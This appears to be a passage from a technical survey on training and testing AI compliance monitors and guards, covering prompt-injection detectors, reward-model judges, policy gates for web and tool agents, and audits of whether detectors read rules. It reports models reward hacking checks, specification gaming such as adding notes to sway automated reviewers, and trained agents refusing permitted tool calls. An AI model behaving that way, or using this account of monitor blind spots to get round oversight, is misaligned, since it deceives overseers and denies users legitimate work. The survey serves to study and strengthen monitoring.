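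Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call choosing a method's settings a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose them. They compared three ways of choosing: by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain in turn after training on the others, and by accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. They don't accept the third as a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much a better choice of settings could improve accuracy.

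### DomainBed and ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for domain generalization. For example, some penalise a network if its internal representation reveals which domain an example came from, and others give extra weight to the domains with the largest errors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, to compare such methods under equal conditions. They tested eight of them, along with ordinary training on the pooled data, on seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They gave every method the same number of tuning attempts and trained 45,900 networks in total.

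| How the experimenters chose the model | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out within the training domains | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Labelled examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

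Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, is an exception to these averages. It is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affects which label goes with an image, because the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When the experimenters chose models using labels from the test domain, a specialised method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they chose using spare training examples, the two scored 51.8% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a specialised method helped on the dataset closest to a change of meaning, but finding the settings that helped took labels from the target domain. A shop with a few dozen human labels on pressure might do well to use some of them to choose between monitors.

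Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that, on phone sensor data, no alternative training objective significantly beat ordinary training, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings tested. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions the older image benchmarks because their domains are not well separated and large models may have seen the images in pretraining. Good scores on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar data.

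*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for monitors that take the rule as input. Posterior drift means that the same input deserves different labels in different domains, as a trace does when the rule changes. The paper proposes telling the model which domain it is in. On PACS, adding a short description such as "a pencil sketch" beat ordinary pooled training on most shifts, although the gain was marginal for the largest models. However, this test changed the style of the pictures but not the meaning of the labels, since a pencil sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog".

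#### The same problem in detectors of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the design to text that a safety monitor might read. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, some harmless and some containing attacks or harmful requests. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset withheld from training. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

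Performance on any one new dataset was also hard to predict. The classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in a withheld dataset called InjecAgent, and the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Accuracy probably fell partly because many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label a prompt by recognising its dataset. Another classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. This can't explain the whole fall, since accuracy also dropped by 12.5 points on the datasets that contain a real mixture of both. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including some of the kind DomainBed tested, and they changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

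Developers with a formal oracle can avoid part of this problem by making sure that every business supplies both violations and compliant traces.

### What GENIES found about learned judges

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built an early testbed specifically for oversight. Nobody can directly check a judge's verdicts on tasks that are too hard to measure, so the team collected 69 shifts between tasks that people can score, hoping that methods that work on these will also work on tasks that people can't check. The judges are *reward models*, which read an instruction and two responses and pick the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing is right 50% of the time. ChatGPT wrote much of the data. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with the labels 94% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on the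 dataset that asks which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes.

Most of the shifts are large changes in subject, difficulty, language or format. LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, handled many of these well. After training on Python programming tasks, it scored 84% on questions about US history, and after training on easy visual puzzles written out as text, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues designed the remaining shifts to find out what the judge had learned. In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the accurate and helpful one, so their new examples separated these qualities. The trained judge tended to prefer the right answer even when an instruction explicitly asked for a wrong one, and it preferred the disobedient response when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it. The stated standard had not changed,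 but the judge had apparently learned a different one that gave the same verdicts in training, like the shortcut detector that passes every refund and address case.

The researchers looked for this other standard by comparing the trained judge with a crude policy that always picks the response to which the untrained model assigns the higher probability. The two agreed on 70% of the test examples, while the trained judge was right on only 66%. The overlap in their mistakes was only weakly related to how good a guide probability was in the training data, which counts against the idea that the judge had learned to use probability as a shortcut. Larger models did better on the big changes of subject and difficulty, but on average no better on the shifts designed to expose a wrong standard.

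#### Which remedies helped

For a harder benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised badly. They scored each training method by

(*S* − *Z*) / *T*

where *S* is accuracy on the target after training on the source, *Z* is the accuracy of the crude probability policy, and *T* is the best accuracy they could get by training on target data. If *Z* is 50%, *S* is 59% and *T* is 90%, the score is 10%. A method that matched target training on every shift would average about 48%.

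Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 4%. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, averaged 12%. It averages the model's internal activations separately for good and bad responses, then scores a new response by how far its activations lie in the direction from the bad average to the good one. It was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because those shifts were chosen partly because it failed on them. Across all the large changes of subject, difficulty and format, the two methods tied at 7%.

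The ranking reversed when the researchers trained and tested on the same task. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy and Mass Mean Shift reached 86%. A developer who chose the method that was more accurate on familiar cases would have picked the one that transferred worse.

A few target examples often helped more than a change of method. Including six in a training set of 650 completely changed the result on most shifts. The exception was a set in which the better response was always the shorter one. The judge kept choosing short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted this pattern. The shop therefore has good reason to add some human-labelled pressure cases to the oracle's labels, and to test afterwards whether the monitor still relies on its shortcut.

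LLaMA-30B was a base model that had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so newer models may not make these particular mistakes. But the 2026 results on malicious prompts and on misconduct suggest that the underlying problem remains.

### Harder problems under the same standard

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether an evaluator trained on easy problems can judge solutions to hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained the evaluators, which were process reward models and variants of them, on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, and supplied only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

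They used the evaluators to improve another model's answers. One method, *weighted voting*, samples many solutions to a problem, adds up the evaluator's scores for each final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones.

Using the evaluator's scores as rewards in training gave much weaker evidence. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5, a gain of about seven of the 262 test problems at those levels. A model trained only on easy questions, with rewards for correct final answers and no evaluator, reached 14.1% on those same problems. The evaluator and the extra hard questions together therefore account for about two of the additional correct answers.

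The results on code are clearer. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory programming problems and used it to choose among 16 attempts at each harder problem. With the larger model, a single attempt solved 3.3% of 300 interview-level problems, and the evaluator's choice solved 10.7%, about 22 more problems. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from none to three.

These experiments measured the answers the evaluator selected but did not directly measure how often its verdicts on hard solutions were right. FoVer later supplied some of that evidence by showing that training on grade-school proofs improved the detection of wrong steps in olympiad-level solutions. A monitor can therefore learn from easy cases and judge harder ones when the standard stays the same. In all of these experiments, the standard for a correct step or program was the same at every level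 of difficulty.

### PolicyGuardBench and unfamiliar websites

The cleanest result on new subject matter for agents comes from PolicyGuardBench, introduced in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*. It contains 59,997 policy-trace pairs, built from 2,195 policies and 733 traces of web agents. The agents worked on five kinds of site: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, Reddit, the code-hosting service GitLab and a map service.

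GPT-4o drafted the policies from the traces, and the researchers filtered them. A typical policy is "Do not click 'Delete' without a prior confirmation step". The researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand. Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, labelled the rest in the same style, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. When people independently relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time, so these labels are less exact than a formal oracle's.

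The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs and compared it with much larger models that had only a prompt:

| Monitor | Accuracy on the main test |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PolicyGuardBench | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 90.5% |

A model that always answered "no violation" would be right about 58% of the time on the whole set. About nine in ten of the trained model's errors were missed violations. If the test has the same mix of cases as the whole set, the trained model missed nearly one violation in five, so it is a less reliable safeguard than you would expect from its 90% accuracy.

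In the leave-one-domain-out test, the trained monitor averaged 93.3% on the kinds of site it had trained on and 90.8% on the withheld one. Scores on the withheld kinds ranged from 90.2% to 91.7%. Most of what the monitor learned evidently did not depend on the particular website.

That is a strong result, but the withheld sites differ from the training sites less than they may appear to. The same model drafted the policies for every site, and the researchers wanted each policy to contain a single, clear constraint that could be checked against the trace. They removed policies that were too broad or impossible to verify, which would probably have excluded the pressure rule. The monitor was tested on new sites and new policies, but a violation still meant a required click that was missing, a forbidden click that occurred, or two clicks in the wrong order. Its accuracy on withheld sites is also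 slightly higher than the agreement between people and the labels, so it may have partly learned the labelling patterns of the model that labelled the data.

The paper also includes a less deliberate test of transfer to a new meaning of "violation". The researchers ran seven existing safety classifiers, from the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families, on the same task. Developers had trained these to recognise harmful content, but an agent can break a shop's policy without producing any. None scored above 58%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer. Some versions of Llama Guard marked almost everything as a violation, and another marked almost nothing.

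### AutoMonitor-Bench and unfamiliar misconduct

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, made the change of meaning on purpose. They trained monitors on misconduct that is easy to construct and tested them on a subtler kind. The benchmark has 3,010 test cases, in pairs of one bad and one acceptable response to the same sort of request, and each kind of misconduct got its labels in a different way:

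| Kind of misconduct | Test cases | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Human preference ratings for harmful answers; an existing synthetic set of secure and insecure programs |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Comparison with a known answer: the model was right without a misleading hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Agreement between two trained reviewers |

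*Specification gaming* means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success, such as by adding a note to persuade an automated reviewer. The sycophancy labels are the most like those from a formal oracle, because a program can compare the answers with the answer key. The gaming labels needed human judgment, as labels for pressure would.

The training set has 153,581 examples and no specification gaming. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and repeated the experiment with one of eight billion. They report how many violations each monitor missed and how often it flagged acceptable behaviour. Since half the test cases are violations, the average of the two figures is the monitor's overall error rate, and guessing gives 50%. These are the results of the larger model on specification gaming, with the averages added:

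| Training data | Code: missed | Code: false alarms | Code: average | Questions: missed | Questions: false alarms | Questions: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 46.6% | 45.0% | 37.2% | 12.8% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code | 89.9% | 1.0% | 45.5% | 55.7% | 0.2% | 28.0% |
| Harmful answers | 44.3% | 19.1% | 31.7% | 35.1% | 1.9% | 18.5% |
| Sycophantic answers | 15.2% | 79.0% | 47.1% | 12.0% | 21.1% | 16.6% |
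| All the training data | 77.9% | 0.7% | 39.3% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 21.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the training generalises poorly, and the rate of missed violations supports this. After training on all the data, the monitor missed 78% of the gaming in code, compared with 43% before training.

Training on insecure code made the monitor less likely to flag anything unfamiliar, while training on sycophantic answers made it flag most of the code it saw, including false alarms. Its overall error on gaming in code barely changed in either case, which suggests that training mainly moved its threshold. Training on all the data reduced the overall error from 45.0% to 39.3% on code and from 25.0% to 21.5% on questions. The error fell much more on insecure code, which was in the training data, from 27.2% to 0.6%. AUROC would show how much of the change came from the threshold, but the study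 reports only yes-or-no verdicts.

The harmful answers, labeled by human preferences, gave the largest improvement on gaming in code. The program-checkable sycophancy labels gave the largest improvement on questions but didn't help with code. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Large commercial models that had only a prompt also had difficulty detecting specification gaming. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the violations and falsely flagged 55% of the acceptable responses.

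The prompt may explain much of the poor transfer. The monitor has to judge whether a response contains "misbehavior", and the prompt includes no rule against gaming, whereas a shop's monitor would receive the sentence "Do not pressure the customer" along with the trace. AutoMonitor-Bench is therefore a good reason not to rely on a general idea of misconduct learned from checkable cases, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can apply a new rule stated in words.

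## Experiments that withhold some rules from training

The shop can use a held-out rule test to estimate how well the monitor might handle the uncheckable pressure rule. It trains the monitor on every checkable rule except the address rule, then uses the address rule's oracle to score the monitor's judgments on that rule. It can repeat the test, holding out each checkable rule in turn.

A good score on a withheld rule means little if a near-copy of that rule stays in the training data. For example, a monitor tested on a rule about confirming cancellations might still have been trained on the refund rule, which is almost the same. Withholding every rule about confirmation at once would be a much harder test.

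The main studies that withhold rules train the agent itself, not a separate monitor. An oracle scores the agent's attempts, and the experimenters then check whether the agent also breaks the withheld rules less often. An agent can lower its violation rate by doing nothing, whereas a monitor has to give a verdict on every trace. An agent may also recognise a violation and commit it anyway. The scores therefore don't apply to monitors, but the findings about labels do. If an agent trained on exact labels learns only to avoid a tool, a monitor trained on the same labels could learn to flag every use of that tool.

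### A guard tested on familiar kinds of rule

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study of a separate monitor, *AgentPolicyForge*. They wrote templates for ten families of rules, such as limits on amounts, bans on backdating and requirements for dual approval. Each filled-in template, such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500", comes with a program that checks compliance. Their guard, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, judges a proposed tool call from the policy text and the information visible before the call runs.

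In one run, the checking programs supplied the training labels. The test included 152 violating and 152 compliant episodes from groups of scenarios absent from training. The untrained guard missed a violation in 26 episodes and blocked three compliant ones. After training on the programs' labels, it missed a violation in 17 episodes and blocked four compliant ones. When trained on a language model's labels instead, it missed a violation in only 12 episodes but blocked nine compliant ones.

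All ten families appear in both training and testing, so this is not a held-out rule test. Leaving one family out of training at a time would make it one, and Shang and colleagues name new policy types as future work. They also tested the guard trained on the language model's labels on PolicyGuardBench, where a violation is usually a missing, forbidden or misplaced click. What the guard had learned about amounts and approvals made almost no difference there. It missed 9.93% of violations before and after training, and its false alarm rate went from 8.95% to 8.64%, so it had some room to improve.

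### From a written policy to a gate

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* comes closer to withholding rules. Its labels come from a *compiled policy gate*, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and refuses those that the policy forbids. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how to produce such a gate from an ordinary policy document. A language model proposes candidate rules for each sentence several times, and a majority vote keeps the rules that recur. Fixed checks then repair or discard faulty rules, and those that remain become the gate.

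The checks are necessary because a program enforces a rule even when the rule is bad. In one case, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline policy and 13% for a retail policy.

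Some well-formed rules are still wrong. To find them, Yu and colleagues replay the gate over recorded runs of an unguarded agent and check which calls it would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task. One draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls in those runs. The gate does not cover rules about what an agent may *say*, so it would never apply the pressure rule.

For *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Min-Young Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of three AgentDojo suites: banking, travel, and a workspace with email, calendars and files. The compiled gates contain ten rules, built from five predicates:

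| Predicate | What makes it true | Actions it guards |
|---|---|---|
| recipient_unknown | Neither the user nor the account history mentions the recipient | payments |
| target_not_user_named | The user did not name the address, hotel, file or other target | emails, bookings, calendar events, sharing and deleting files |
| password_not_from_user | The new password appears in none of the user's messages | password changes |
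| body_has_unnamed_url | The message contains a link the user did not give | emails |
| action_requested_by_user | For a payment, the user or the account history mentions the recipient; for most other changes, a user message contains one of twelve request words, such as "send" or "cancel" | payments, account changes, travel calendar events, deleting emails |

### How the gate's verdicts become training data

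The trainee was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It attempted each training task several times, with and without hidden instructions meant to divert it, for a total of 2,351 runs. Yu replayed every run through the gate and marked the calls the gate would have blocked.

The first stage of training was ordinary fine-tuning on 158 runs that completed their task without a refused call. For the second stage, Yu made 113 pairs of runs on the same task. The *chosen* run in each pair completed the task without a refused call. Yu cut off the *rejected* run right after the turn in which the agent made a refused call.

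A standard method called direct preference optimization trains on such pairs. Let *m* be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen run, minus the same amount for the rejected run. The main part of the loss is

−log σ(0.1*m*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Before training, *m* is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen run becomes relatively more likely. The rule isn't part of the loss, so the agent has to work out from the pairs what was wrong with the rejected runs.

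To find out what the verdicts contributed, Yu kept the chosen runs and varied how the rejected ones were selected. All the tests used tasks withheld from training, with hidden instructions present and the gate switched off:

| Training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| First stage only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Rejected runs contain a violation | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
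| Rejected runs are any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Rejected runs are failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Rejected runs are successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

When the rejected runs contained no violation, the second stage didn't reduce violations at all. Practice with preference pairs therefore can't explain the fall to 10.3%, so the verdicts must have mattered. The FoVer experiments on formal proofs lacked this kind of control. The violation-free control had only 73 pairs, but training on a random 73 of the gate's pairs gave a violation rate of 6.2%, so the small number of pairs doesn't explain the control's result either. Training on labels for successful attacks stopped attacks equally well but left twice as many violations, because a forbidden call often fails to achieve what the attacker wanted.

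The test uses new traces under known rules. The same gate chose the training pairs and counted the violations, so the test can't reveal the gate's mistakes.

### The withheld suite

In another experiment, Yu trained the agent only on banking and travel and tested it on the workspace suite. The share of workspace runs with violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for an agent trained on all three suites. Task completion rose from 34.8% to 42.9%.

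The workspace tasks and compiled rules were new to the agent, but much of their content was familiar. Three of the four workspace rules use predicates from the travel suite, and the two suites share the tools for sending email and creating calendar events. The improvement followed the shared tools:

| Tool | Also used in training? | Runs with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create calendar event | yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
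| Send email | yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete email | no | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete file | no | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most informative for a monitor. The rule for deleting files uses target_not_user_named, which the agent had trained on with emails and hotels. If the agent had learned "do not act on a target the user did not name", it should have applied that to files, but its violations of the file rule more than doubled. The numbers are small and come from one training run, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the rule transferred to deleting files.

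The perfect score on email is also ambiguous. On these test tasks the untrained agent never sent an email that the gate would have allowed, so an agent that had learned never to send email would score just as well. Only one predicate, the one about links in messages, was entirely new, and it applies only to email. Yu claims "measurable transfer, not general policy semantics", which seems right. Yu also acknowledges writing the workspace policy and extending the predicates with the attackers' goals in mind, so the test tasks were kept out of training but still influenced the design of the gate.

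### Two conditions for informative labels

*Success must not already imply compliance.* On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successful training runs contained a violation, so the verdict added information beyond the run's success. It added very little in the airline part of τ²-Bench, because a task there counts as successful if the final database matches the expected one, and a forbidden change usually prevents a match. Only 1 of 152 successes contained a violation with the gate on, and 10 of 189 with it off.

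The remaining information is in the failures, and learning from those went badly. After preference training on airline runs, the agent changed no bookings in 60 simulated conversations. It still completed 31.7% of its tasks, compared with 21.7% for the untrained agent, because in some tasks the right outcome is no change. A monitor trained on such data could go wrong in a similar way. If nearly every violation comes from a failed run, the monitor can score well in training by recognising failure rather than the violation itself.

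*Each guarded action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts.* If the training data contains only forbidden payments, "never pay" fits it as well as the real rule does. Yu counted the legitimate uses of each tool in an enlarged pool of 3,345 training runs and compared them with the agent's behaviour on test tasks:

| Tool | Legitimate uses in the pool | Allowed calls per 100 test runs, before | After |
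|---|---|---|---|
| Create file (no rule guards it) | 81 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Create calendar event (travel) | 25 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Send money (banking) | 0 | 24.4 | 2.2 |

The agent almost stopped making payments, although some of the payments it stopped making were an attacker's, since the gate also allows those if the recipient is already in the account history. The travel result is worse. The agent's success fell from 64.3% to zero on the two travel test tasks that require a change, both of which involve creating a calendar event. It had 25 legitimate examples to learn from, so satisfying the second condition isn't always enough. Yu also tried limiting the number of rejected runs for each tool to twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall task completion rose, but the agent still solved neither travel task.

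Matched cases can help show whether an agent has learned a rule or just avoids the tool the rule covers. Yu took 41 points in recorded runs where the agent could call a guarded tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. The untrained agent made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the permitted one in 19.5%. After training, it never made the forbidden call, made the permitted one in 24.4%, and made neither in the other 75.6%. It distinguished permitted from forbidden targets for payments and emails, but never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, even when the rules allowed it. About a third of the contexts had also appeared in its rejected training runs, but a smaller model with no such overlap showed the same pattern.

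An agent that avoids a guarded tool corresponds to a monitor that flags every call to that tool. This failure is easier to prevent in a monitor, because a monitor doesn't have to learn from its own behaviour. The shop can collect permitted refunds from other agents, or write them, and use its oracle to label them all.

### Legitimate actions that the gate refused

When a travel user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, the gate blocked the action because "add" is not one of the twelve request words it checks for. With the gate on, the untrained agent's success rate on travel tasks that require a change fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. The gate also blocked a banking user's request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill and not in the user's messages or the account history.

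In 26 of the 71 successful runs that the gate counted as violating, the gate had refused a change the user had asked for. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's successful runs through the gate before any training and checking each refused change, but trained on the faulty rules without correcting them. The same fault would distort a held-out rule test, because a monitor that correctly treated "add an event" as a request would score lower for disagreeing with the oracle.

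### Unseen constraints in instruction following

Research on instruction following withholds more rules at once. Users often attach constraints to a request, such as "use at most 20 sentences", and a short program can check many of them. The standard benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new types, to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general. Leading models scored below 50%.

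They also wrote 29 further types for training, with no overlap with the 58. They trained models by reinforcement learning on these and the IFEval types, rewarding answers that passed the checks:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

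The gains on IFBench are the best evidence so far that learning some checkable rules helps with others. But the test rules differ only modestly from the training rules. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training rules to teach counting, copying and formatting, which are also the main skills IFBench tests.

Two smaller experiments tested how much the benefit shrinks when the training constraints differ from the test constraints. In one, the researchers removed a category of IFEval constraints from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or formatting barely mattered. The untrained model already scored 83% on case and 94% on formatting, higher than on length or keywords, so it had less to gain from training on those two. In the other experiment, the researchers kept the constraints but changed the numbers, for example by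 training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Scores were consistently lower than when the ranges matched. Training on a range wider than the test range worked about as well as matching it, and often better. A team that generates oracle-labelled traces could easily vary the amounts, deadlines and limits in them.

The gap is larger when training and testing use different oracles. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained models only on whether their answers to maths problems were correct. One model's average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. Training instead on constraints checked by code made correct maths solutions harder to find, as the model began to give answers without showing the working.

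The same code checks could score a learned judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) evaluates learned checklist rewards against IFEval's exact verdicts, but it withholds none of the 25 instruction types from its training prompts.

### What a code checker tends to check

The number of constraints in a dataset can overstate their variety. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,887 code-checkable constraints from about 5,000 prompts. These fall into eleven types, and three types make up about 71%: the answer must contain a given string (31.5%), have a given number of paragraphs (22.0%) or begin with given words (18.0%). Two constraints drawn at random are of the same type about a fifth of the time, as if there were only five equally common types.

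Weng and colleagues extracted only constraints on surface features of the text, and note that such checks can't verify facts, reasoning or meaning. A monitor trained on a random sample of these constraints would get most of its training on matching strings and counting paragraphs. Sampling each type equally would reduce the imbalance, but no sampling scheme can add types that the checkers don't cover.

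### Constraints that code cannot check

These checks are one-sided labels for the quality of an answer, since a useless answer can pass. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from an over-trained model. The prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords in the answer. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how far this goes. They trained five model configurations on code-checked constraints. Average success on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality of the answers, as rated by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, many of which no program could check. Training improved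 only 14 of 45 scores. One of the benchmarks, ComplexBench, separates kinds of constraint, and the averages over the five configurations show where the losses fell:

| Constraint | Untrained | Code checks only | Code checks with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 53.4 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Wording | 61.3 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Meaning | 61.1 | 57.2 | 63.9 |
| Usefulness | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.6 |

With code checks alone, only format improved, the kind of constraint closest to those used in training. The safeguard in the last column gives a bonus to answers that pass the checks and remain plausible as answers to the request without the constraint. An answer counts as plausible if its likelihood given that request alone lies between those of two answers from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without. With the safeguard, 40 of the 45 scores improved, including the score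 for meaning in all five configurations. The drop in scores with code checks alone therefore seems to come from models neglecting the request in order to pass the checks, much as Yu's agent avoided guarded tools. No model was trained on the safeguard alone, so it is unclear whether the gain in meaning came from the code-checked constraints or from the safeguard.

A comparison by Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, tests both directions of transfer. They call a constraint *hard* if a program can check it, as with length, keywords and format, and *soft* if it needs judgment, as with style. They trained the same model with rewards for the hard constraints from programs, for the soft ones from a language model, or for both. IFEval contains only code-checkable constraints, while CFBench covers a broad range:

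| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4% | 63% |
| Hard constraints only | 74.7% | 59% |
| Soft constraints only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Both | 84.5% | 72% |

Rewards for soft constraints improved the model's performance on hard constraints slightly more than rewards for hard constraints did. Rewards for hard constraints did not help on the broader benchmark and may have harmed the model's performance there. The comparison favours soft constraints because they made up about 78% of the training data, so the programs used for hard constraints did not check most of what each instruction asked for. For the shop, these results suggest that adding a language model's labels for the pressure rule, even if imperfect, may help more than adding further exact labels for the other rules.

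## Audits that change the rule and keep the case

A monitor can do well on a test without using the rule it receives, as the shortcut detector did when it passed every refund and address case. If the shop's monitor judges 95% of conversations correctly under the refund rule, it may have compared each one with the rule, or it may only have learned that abrupt agents usually break rules.

A *counterfactual audit* can tell these apart by keeping the conversation the same and changing the rule. If an agent refunds £40 without asking, it breaks "No refund before the user confirms" but complies with "No refund above £50 before the user confirms". A monitor that uses the rule should change its verdict when one rule replaces the other, and the oracle can supply both labels. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough audit of this kind in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. They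 call it *rule blindness* when a detector's verdicts stay the same after the rule is removed or swapped.

### Deleting the rule

To audit many models cheaply, Sadhu and colleagues built a detector of their own, the *Internal Compliance Score*. It is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It works like Mass Mean Shift in the GENIES experiments, and averages the activations at the last token of about ten compliant and ten violating texts. If μ₊ is the compliant average, μ₋ the violating one and *a* the activation for a new text, then

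score = *a* · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

With two activations per text, and averages of (3, 1) for compliant texts and (1, 1) for violating ones, the direction would be (1, 0), and a text at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5. That is above 2, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores, so the probe would classify the text as compliant. Further labelled examples determine which layer to read and where to set the threshold.

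The main test used OmniCompliance, which pairs rules from 20 domains, such as data protection and finance, with scenarios based on enforcement cases. Many scenarios came with a stated outcome, such as a fine, so the researchers deleted that field. They then refitted the probe under five conditions:

| Input | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with its own rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
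| Scenario with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule raised the mean by 0.003, and no domain showed a significant drop. Using a rule from the wrong domain did not hurt performance either. Results on four larger models were nearly the same, except that the two Qwen models each had small but significant drops in two of the 20 domains.

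These results reflect the data as much as the probe. Each OmniCompliance scenario describes conduct that a regulator has already judged, and the description usually makes the judgment easy to guess. A probe refitted on such cases can therefore score well without using the rule. Even a direction fitted to separate positive film reviews from negative ones reached a mean AUROC of 0.914. The researchers had decided in advance that their score should significantly beat the best trivial baseline in at least 12 domains, but it did so in 11.

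### A guard that cites the right policy

Fixed safety classifiers such as Llama Guard never receive the shop's rule, so they can't follow it. A guard built to read rules is a fairer test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained one that takes a numbered list of policies and a conversation, and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken policies. For speed, it reasons in ten hidden vectors instead of words. To stop it memorising, they designed the training data so that no two examples would share a policy list.

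Sadhu and colleagues gave this guard 200 violating cases, each with the violated policy and four irrelevant ones from other domains. It flagged 182. They then changed the list:

| Change to the list | Verdicts that became "safe" | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the violated policy | 44.5% | 100% |
| Replace it with a counterpart that permits the conduct | 7.1% | 100% |
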